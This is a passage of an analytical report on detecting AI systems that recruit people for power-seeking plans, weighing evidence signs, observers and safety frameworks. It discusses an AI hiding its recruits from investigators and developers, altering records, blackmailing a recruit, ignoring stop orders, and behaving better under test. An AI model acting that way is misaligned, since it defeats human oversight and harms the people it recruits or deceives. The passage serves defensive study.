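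Investigators should also look at what happens after an AI introduces two recruits. The introduction is strong evidence of a coordination-led strategy if the recruits then exchange plans or wait for each other before acting, but it may have been only a friendly suggestion if they never speak again. Similarly, an AI that asks a recruit to bring in a friend may only be trying to persuade one more person.

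### Roles, deadlines and checks

Assigned roles are useful evidence of a coordination-led strategy when the recruits' jobs differ and together cover everything a project needs. An AI that relies on persuasion has less reason to care which recruit does what. Titles alone are weaker evidence, because many volunteers like having one and a movement can hand out titles that involve no work.

Deadlines are more common than roles in ordinary persuasion. Elections have a date, petitions close, and salespeople invent cut-offs to hurry customers. A deadline points to coordination when it depends on someone else's. A salesperson wouldn't move one customer's cut-off because another customer was late, but if an electrician is running a week late and the AI moves the server delivery back by a week, the two jobs almost certainly belong to one schedule.

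Checks on finished work are weaker evidence of coordination. An organiser needs to know whether the power is on before it sends in the installers, but anyone who pays for unrelated errands also wants proof that they were done. Persuaders check results too, through polls and follow-up questions. A check is stronger evidence when the organiser uses one recruit's result to instruct another, such as by sending the electrician's photograph of a finished socket to the installers.

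A lack of checks isn't good evidence against coordination. Ahrne and Brunsson (2019) note in *Organization Unbound* that a firm may not monitor its employees if it is confident that customers will complain about bad service. An AI could similarly rely on the installer to complain if there was no power. Ahrne and Brunsson also point out that monitoring can be secret, in which case the recruits couldn't report it.

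### Money, access and replacements

Money or access that passes between recruits is evidence that they work together. One recruit might pay another's rent, hand over a key, or share a password needed for the next task. Payments from an organiser to individual recruits are much weaker evidence, since the organiser can pay twenty people for twenty unrelated jobs.

The Tenth Circuit drew a similar line when it compared Caldwell's case with earlier ones. Drug buyers who pooled their money to negotiate a lower price could count as a single conspiracy. Lending a dealer scales wasn't enough by itself, even though the lender knew what they were for, because it could have been a favour between friends. Recruits who know one another will often do such favours. An organiser can also avoid leaving this kind of evidence by holding all the money itself, although two recruits may still have to use the same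 building or account.

Replacing people who leave is a good sign of a coordination-led strategy if the vacancy is specific. A persuader that loses a convert may look for another one anywhere, while an organiser that loses its electrician needs another electrician near the same warehouse before the servers arrive. Ordinary employers also fill specific vacancies, and a persuasion campaign would replace its best speaker, so the sign is stronger when other people's work stops until the replacement comes.

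This evidence may arrive too late to be much use. If each of four recruits has a 10 percent chance of leaving in any month, there is about a 66 percent chance that none leaves in the first month, so an investigator who saw no replacements by then would learn almost nothing from it.

### Requests for action

Some plans can't succeed by changing opinions alone. To get a warehouse full of servers, an AI has to ask someone to do something, whereas it may be able to make people dislike a politician without asking them to do anything.

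China's censors seem to have used a related distinction between criticism and collective action. King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism But Silences Collective Expression*, collected millions of posts from nearly 1,400 social media services before the censors could remove them. They found that harsh criticism of the state did not make a post more likely to be removed, and concluded that the censors were targeting posts that might encourage people to act together. Censorship also rose sharply when the artist Ai Weiwei's arrest in April 2011 set off a burst of posts about him. King attributes this rise to the potential for protest, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard team probes Chinese censorship of social media*.

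Others have questioned this explanation or offered different ones. *Dilemma of Criticism* contrasts it with the view that censors ban news that threatens the ruling party's legitimacy, and Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019) re-examined the finding in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*. Even if King and colleagues are right about what the censors feared, the removed posts might never have led to a protest.

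A request for action is probably the weakest of these signs, because a software maintainer can approve code alone and people can sign a petition separately. It is a stronger sign when the request would make no sense unless others had received one too, such as "bring the second key at noon".

### How much each sign should change the odds

The figures in this example are illustrative. An investigator is sure that an AI's plan is either coordination-led or persuasion-led, and puts the odds of coordination at 1 to 4 (a 20 percent probability). The investigator then finds tailored messages, followed by tasks that depend on one another.

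| Evidence so far | Chance of the new sign if coordination-led | Chance if persuasion-led | Likelihood ratio | Probability of coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 20% |
| Tailored messages | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | 22% |
| Tailored messages and interdependent tasks | 0.7 | 0.05 | 14 | 80% |

To update the odds, the investigator multiplies them by each likelihood ratio:

1/4 × 1.125 × 14 ≈ 3.94

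Odds of 3.94 to 1 are a probability of about 80 percent. The tailored messages hardly changed this, since the probability would have been 78 percent without them.

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the signs are independent once the strategy is known. Under that assumption, if an investigator already knew whether a plan was persuasion-led or coordination-led, finding tailored messages wouldn't make interdependent tasks any more or less likely.

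This is often false for signs of organisation, which tend to occur together. Suppose the investigator also finds deadlines, which occur in 60 percent of coordination-led plans and 10 percent of persuasion-led ones. Multiplying the odds by 6 would raise the probability to 96 percent. But the few persuasion-led plans with interdependent tasks are probably those with staff, who often have deadlines. If half of these persuasion-led plans have deadlines, compared with 80 percent of coordination-led plans with interdependent tasks, the correct ratio is only 1.6 and the probability rises to 86 percent. An investigator who treated roles, deadlines and checks as independent signs could become almost certain that a plan is coordination-led after finding a single work schedule.

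The result also depends heavily on the 0.05, which is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. If one persuasion-led plan in five involved interdependent tasks, rather than one in twenty, the ratio would fall from 14 to 3.5 and the final probability to about 50 percent. Far too few cases are known to decide between these figures. The calculation is still useful because it shows the investigator which guess matters most.

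Failing to find a sign can also be evidence, as in the Sherlock Holmes story Heuer mentions, where the vital clue is a dog that did not bark. If the investigator searched thoroughly and found no interdependent tasks, the likelihood ratio would be 0.3 divided by 0.95, and the probability of coordination would fall from 22 to about 8 percent. After reading only one recruit's messages, however, the investigator might have a 10 percent chance of noticing such tasks in a coordination-led plan and a 1 percent chance in a persuasion-led one. Finding none would then lower the probability only to about 20 percent.

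An AI that expects an investigation may try to hide some of these signs or fake others. Heuer suggests noting how easily someone could conceal or fake each piece of evidence, and warns analysts not to dismiss deception just because they have seen no evidence of it. An organiser can hide a payment, invent a job title or avoid introducing its recruits to each other, but it can't as easily stop the servers needing power. Signs that an organiser could remove only by damaging its own plan deserve the most weight.

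### Organised people with ordinary aims

A bakery would show nearly all of these signs. Its staff have different jobs and a rota, the manager checks the bread, several people have keys, and somebody replaces the baker who leaves. Ahrne and Brunsson identify five elements that firms, states and associations have in common: membership, rules, monitoring, sanctions and a hierarchy that determines who decides. Charities and trade unions have these elements too. When a union calls a strike, it picks a day and relies on its members to stop work together.

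The signs can therefore help to identify a coordination-led way of working, but they can't show that anyone is making a bid for power. If a hostile project and an ordinary firm each have a 70 percent chance of showing interdependent tasks, the likelihood ratio is 1, so observing such tasks doesn't help to distinguish them. Luna, the AI that ran a San Francisco shop, would correctly be identified as an organiser on this evidence, though it was an ordinary employer.

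Treating the signs as proof of hostility could do real harm. If King and colleagues are right, China's censors removed posts that might bring people together, whether or not those posts opposed the government. A defender who investigated every well-organised group that used an AI would make a similar mistake, and would spend most of the time on harmless groups such as bakeries.

Evidence about aims has to come from elsewhere. One possible sign is that the AI conceals who directs the work. Ahrne and Brunsson argue that decision makers in organisations are normally visible, so people know whom to blame or protest to. It is therefore unusual if recruits can't find out who gives their orders.

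But there are innocent reasons for concealment. Companies use anonymous shoppers to test their own stores, and land buyers hide their identity to keep the price down. Suppose that one in 1,000 AI-run projects is a bid for power, and that 80 percent of those hide who directs them, compared with 5 percent of legitimate projects. Concealment is then 16 times as common among bids for power, but finding it raises the probability of a bid for power only from 0.1 to about 1.6 percent. That might justify a closer look, but not much more. A second independent sign of the same strength would raise the probability to about 20 percent.

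It would be more worrying if the AI hid the work from its own developers and users. A company might reasonably tell its AI not to give a technician a client's name, but it is very unlikely to tell the AI to hide the technician's work from the company itself. Investigators could also check whether the AI gathers much more money or access than its stated job needs, or carries on after an authorised person tells it to stop. They could also check whether it changes records when someone asks about them, as the agent that pressed the software maintainer did.

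Each of these signs could still have a less sinister explanation. An agent with a poor memory may lose an instruction to stop, as Luna lost its staff rota. Or a human criminal may have told the AI to hide the work. The aim is then hostile, but the AI isn't misaligned, because it is doing what its user wants. To tell these cases apart, investigators would have to compare what the AI did with what its developers and users had asked for.

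### Mixed and changing strategies

The odds calculation compared only two strategies, but many plans combine them, as the warehouse plan does. Heuer advises analysts to list all the reasonable explanations before weighing the evidence, so a mixed strategy should be on the list.

Suppose the investigator starts with a 60 percent probability of a persuasion-led plan, 20 percent of a coordination-led one and 20 percent of an even mixture. If a mixed plan is as likely as a coordination-led one to show both tailored messages and interdependent tasks, finding both signs lowers the probability of a persuasion-led plan to about 9 percent and raises the other two to about 46 percent each. The investigator can then be fairly confident that the recruits are working together, but still doesn't know how much the plan depends on persuasion. To find out, the investigator would have to ask what each recruit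 believed and received, and whether they would have done the job for the money alone.

Assessing each part of a plan separately may be easier. In the warehouse plan, the conversations with the manager are mostly persuasion, while the technicians' work is mostly coordination. If the manager changed their mind, the technicians would lose the building, so defenders might stop the whole plan just by showing the manager that the AI had deceived them. Defenders who label the whole plan "coordination-led" might spend their time on the technicians instead.

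Strategies can also change over time. An AI might spend three months privately convincing residents that a new data centre would be good for their town, then organise twelve of them to speak at a planning meeting in an agreed order. The first stage is persuasion-led. The second depends much more on coordination, although the residents' speeches are also meant to persuade the planners. Investigators can distinguish the stages by dating each sign. If they put all the messages together, they might wrongly conclude that the AI used a mild mixture of both strategies throughout.

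A change can also go the other way. If AI systems replaced the clerks and guards in the ministry plan, rotas from the earlier stage would no longer describe the plan.

### Two labels or a scale?

Since so many plans are mixed, it might be better to describe how organised a plan is than to put it in one of two classes. Ahrne and Brunsson similarly call a group "partially organised" if it uses only some of their five elements. In their example, people who play darts at the same bar might start with a list of members and later need someone in charge of a team. *Resurrecting Organization*, a reply to this line of work, describes it as placing degrees of "organizationality" on a continuum from partial to complete organisation.

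Two plans could be very different even if an investigator counts the same number of elements in each. A club with a membership list and rules has two of the five elements, and so does a scheme that checks strangers' work and punishes failure. The count also doesn't measure how far the AI relies on persuasion, which needs its own scale.

A more direct measure of interdependence is the share of the result that would disappear if one person left. In the earlier four-person game, four recruits gain 20 in total and three gain 6, so losing one of the four removes 70 percent of the gain. The loss would have been 25 percent if the four had acted separately and contributed equally, and 100 percent if the job had needed all four.

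The effect of losing one recruit is a misleading measure of how much recruits depend on one another when a plan has spare people. If any five of six recruits can do a job, losing one has no effect, even though the remaining five depend on one another completely. An investigator would have to consider what happens if two leave. Estimating the loss also requires a good idea of the plan's purpose, which investigators may discover last.

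A graded description is probably better for recording what an AI did, especially if it includes separate figures for persuasion and interdependence and the stage of the plan they cover. The two labels are still useful when someone has to act before the figures are available. Looking for the other recruits is a sensible first step if a plan looks mainly coordination-led, but if it looks mainly persuasion-led, it may be more urgent to give the person talking to the AI some evidence from another source.

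## Who could observe these signs, and what do developers and regulators look for?

If an AI secretly set up a warehouse full of servers, the evidence would be split among several observers. The AI's developer would have the conversations that persuaded the manager, a job marketplace would have the offers to the technicians, and a bank would have the payment records. Each might notice something odd but be unable to tell whether the AI was relying on persuasion or on organising a group.

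### What each party can see

| Party | What it can see | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Conversations with its own models, and the messages and payments those models send through connected tools | What people say to one another elsewhere |
| Social platform | Accounts, groups, who contacts whom, and any messages it can read | Whether anyone got paid or did the work |
| Marketplace | Tasks, applicants, hires and messages sent through the site | What the work is for |
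| Payment firm | Who paid whom, how much and when | What either side believed |
| Employer | Attendance, finished work, and use of company keys, money and accounts | Conversations on an employee's own phone |
| Recruit | What the AI said and offered, the task, and any colleagues they met | The other recruits, and often who is in charge |

The developer may have the widest view. If one AI agent hires all twenty technicians, its record of tool use will contain every offer and deadline, and the developer can check whether the jobs fit together. This only works if someone reads the record. Nobody was monitoring the model when an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI has since required closer monitoring of its most capable training runs, which adds about 20 percent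 to the computing they need. A developer also has no records of a model that somebody else runs on their own machines.

A marketplace's operators can see which account posted each job, so they could notice that several jobs belong together. Mehta and Deshkumar could read RentAHuman's public listings but not the private messages between posters and workers, which the site's operators can presumably read. A payment firm could connect jobs on different sites if the same account paid for them, though a shared account is only weak evidence that the jobs are related.

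Only the recruits can say whether the AI convinced them or they just wanted the money. A technician who reports a strange job gives investigators one address and one task. Investigators would need someone else's records to find the other nineteen.

### Why persuasion leaves the clearer record

A single conversation can contain a whole act of persuasion. An investigator who read the politician's chats with the AI could find the accusation against the adviser, the politician's doubts and the AI's answers to them, and then check whether the accusation was true.

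A tie between two recruits is harder to find because another company may hold half of the evidence. Suppose an organiser has twenty recruits and one company has conversation records for six of them, or 30 percent. Twenty people form 190 pairs, and the company has records for both people in only 15 of those pairs, or 8 percent. One recruit's records may be enough if that recruit mentions the other by name, but a recruit who has never heard of the others can't name them.

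Evidence tends to be scattered in this way. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that the people the company catches seldom use only one platform, and that some use different AI models at different stages of their work.

### What OpenAI has caught

OpenAI investigated a scam network in Cambodia after a lead from WhatsApp, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI reveals how criminals used ChatGPT to run scams* (2026). Scammers had used ChatGPT to write and translate messages that promised guaranteed returns, hurried people with expiring offers, and asked them to keep the conversation private. The network had also used ChatGPT to advertise jobs with free flights and meals, translate messages between staff, and track workers' debts, fines and visas. Some conversations mentioned detention and attempts to escape, so the network may have been holding some of its workers by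 force.

OpenAI could see both the persuasion and the organisation because the network used the same product for both. An investigator with only the messages to victims would have found plenty of persuasion but might have learnt nothing about the workforce behind it.

A Russian operation in Latin America left better evidence of organisation than of persuasion. OpenAI announced on 8 October 2026 that it had banned the accounts behind the operation, which ran a fake think tank called the Social Research Center. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that the centre employed local people to interview experts and write reports, and that they apparently did not know they were working for Russians. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, much of what the centre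 published seems to have been these employees' own research. A search of its website for machine-written propaganda might therefore have found very little.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) adds that in most cases OpenAI did not see the operators making campaign material. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports for an unknown superior, and those reports described the centre.

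Internal reports are not entirely reliable, since people write them to impress their bosses. The operators asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for, even ones they had nothing to do with, and OpenAI could not confirm all their claims. OpenAI did find evidence that the campaign had led politicians in several countries to comment publicly. By contrast, CNA's *China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to help create fake Facebook personas, avoid detection* reports that two China-linked campaigns OpenAI exposed in June got little or no genuine engagement. The operators of one of these campaigns had also left internal work reports on ChatGPT.

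People ran all of these operations and left records of how they were organised because they used ChatGPT for office work. A misaligned AI would have no superior to write reports for, so its developer would have to rely on the record of its tool use. OpenAI can report only the operations it finds, so these cases can't show how many it misses.

### Seven rules for screening job listings

A marketplace could screen tasks before workers see them. Mehta and Deshkumar tested a simple version of this on the 303 RentAHuman listings. Two people labelled every listing by hand and settled their 24 disagreements by discussion. The researchers then wrote seven rules. Some checked for phrases such as requests to create accounts or share passwords, and others checked for contact details outside the site or for listings recruiting many workers at a low price.

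Together the rules flagged 52 listings. The researchers counted 51 of these as abuse and one as a false alarm. The rule about many cheap workers flagged 35 by itself, including the false alarm.

This result doesn't show how well the rules would perform on new listings, because the researchers wrote them after labelling the listings and then tested them on the same listings. They already knew which cases the rules had to catch. They argue that finishing the labels first prevented circularity, but this only kept the rules from influencing the initial labels. The researchers could still fit the rules to those labels. The rules also prompted them to re-examine two listings that one labeller had considered borderline, and they confirmed both as abuse. If they had judged both harmless, there would have been three false alarms.

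The count of 51 is also hard to interpret. The researchers' table of abuse types adds up to only 35 listings, and they don't explain the difference. They also labelled some odd cases as relevant to security, including the cold Pepsi for David in Barcelona and the phone call to check a public institution's opening hours. A marketplace that wanted to stop only serious abuse might count both as false alarms. A fairer test would apply the unchanged rules to a later batch of listings, with labellers who didn't know what the rules had flagged.

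None of the seven rules compares one listing with another, which is the bigger limitation for telling the two strategies apart. They would pass an ordinary job installing servers even if the same account had advertised for an electrician at the same address. The marketplace has the records to compare listings, and could start with accounts that post many jobs in one place.

### What the safety frameworks name

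Large AI developers publish frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they test for. The European Union has a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show they comply with the EU AI Act. The table shows which of three dangers appear in each document.

| Document | Persuading a mass audience | Manipulating individuals | Organising people |
|---|---|---|---|
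| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | No | No | No |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Yes | Not specifically | No |
| Google's Frontier Safety Framework, April 2026 | Not specifically | Yes, in high-stakes contexts | No |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Yes | Yes, if they make high-stakes decisions | No |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) and now handles it through limits on political campaigning, investigations of misuse, and the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. The company argued that persuasion didn't meet the framework's definition of severe harm and needed solutions from society as a whole. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness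 Framework 2.0*, found this argument "entirely unpersuasive".

OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, but it was responding to its models' hacking abilities. In late October it revised the Model Spec around five values, which include honesty and human agency. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI says its models don't yet fully live up to the new text.

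OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for meeting the company's legal duties, puts manipulation back on the list. It defines harmful manipulation mainly through influence operations, election interference and other "coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion". Here "coordinated" describes the campaign, not people whose jobs depend on one another. The document sets three levels of danger each for hacking, weapons and loss of control over a model, but none for manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory". The company thinks monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand.

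Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) comes closer to one-to-one persuasion. A model reaches its threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts over the course of its interactions with people, and severe harm is likely to result. Google also calls this level exploratory, and it covers only misuse by people. A separate threshold for misaligned AI depends on whether a model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough to undermine human control.

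Google DeepMind (2026) describes tests that could help with both problems. Researchers measure people's attitudes, randomly assign them to talk to an AI or join a comparison group that doesn't, then measure their attitudes and behaviour again. Some of the AIs are explicitly told to steer people and others aren't. The tests measure how often an AI tries to manipulate people (its propensity) as well as how well it succeeds. Propensity matters more for a misaligned AI, because nobody would have told it to manipulate anyone.

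The EU Code has the broadest definition of the four documents. It covers distorting people's behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, so it would include both the voters and the politician with the longtime adviser.

None of the four includes organising people as a danger in itself. This is reasonable, because a test of whether an AI can organise people would flag a skill that any competent project manager has. Parts of a coordination-led strategy do fall under other headings. OpenAI's loss-of-control category includes conduct that would be extortion or theft if a human did it, so it would cover an AI that blackmailed a recruit. An AI that openly paid the same recruit would not meet that description.

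Developers could fill some of this gap by testing an AI's behavior rather than its capabilities. They could give it a long task, a budget and access to a simulated marketplace, and see whether it hires more people than the task needs or hides them from its user. Regulators would benefit too, because they mostly learn about these risks from developers' reports on their own models, and a danger that isn't in a developer's framework may never appear in its reports.

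### Telling people that they are dealing with an AI

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI. The duty doesn't apply where this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person, or to some systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime.

An AI like Luna, which sometimes told job applicants it was an AI only when they asked, would probably put its provider in breach of the EU's disclosure rule. The rule is harder to apply to a marketplace listing, because a worker may read the listing and do the job without exchanging a message with the software behind it. Mehta and Deshkumar want marketplaces to label such listings accurately and to show whether each was posted through the website or by software.

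Telling recruits that they are dealing with an AI might make some of them harder to persuade, though the evidence from AI sales calls and labelled messages is mixed. A technician who is told that her client is an AI might ask more questions, but the disclosure wouldn't tell her what the servers are for or who else is working on them. If she later found that an AI had posed as a person, she would have a clear reason to report it.

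### The privacy objection

Developers already use software and human reviewers to look for misuse. Wider monitoring would mean searching more conversations, keeping them for longer, or sharing them between companies. These conversations can include what people tell chatbots about their health, marriages and politics. A search for signs of organisation would also pick up trade unions and protest groups, whose members may have good reason to fear a record of who is working with whom.

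Such a search would flag mostly innocent people. Suppose one in a million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, or 1,200 people, is involved in a hostile plan. Software that caught 90 percent of them would find 1,080. If it also wrongly flagged 0.4 percent of everyone else, roughly the rate in the RentAHuman test, it would produce about 4.8 million false alarms. Only about one in 4,400 flagged users would be involved in a plan.

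One reply is that developers can monitor what the AI does instead of what users think. They could check only cases where an AI pays outsiders, posts jobs or contacts people on its own initiative. If one user in 1,000 had such a case, the same error rate would produce about 4,800 false alarms instead of 4.8 million. Companies can also share a specific lead without handing over everyone's messages, as WhatsApp did with the tip that helped OpenAI find the Cambodian network.

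This reply works much better for coordination than for persuasion, because an AI that turns a politician against an adviser may do nothing but talk. OpenAI prefers to monitor manipulation after release, which makes the privacy problem harder because a person or a program must then read the conversations. Tests on volunteers avoid this problem, but a model that detects that it is being tested may behave better than it does with the public.

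Consent may ease the privacy problem of checking what AI advisers tell people in powerful posts. A politician who relies on an AI adviser could agree, as a condition of using it, to let an independent reviewer check a random sample of its claims against other sources. The reviewer would see some private conversations, but only those of people who had agreed to this in advance.
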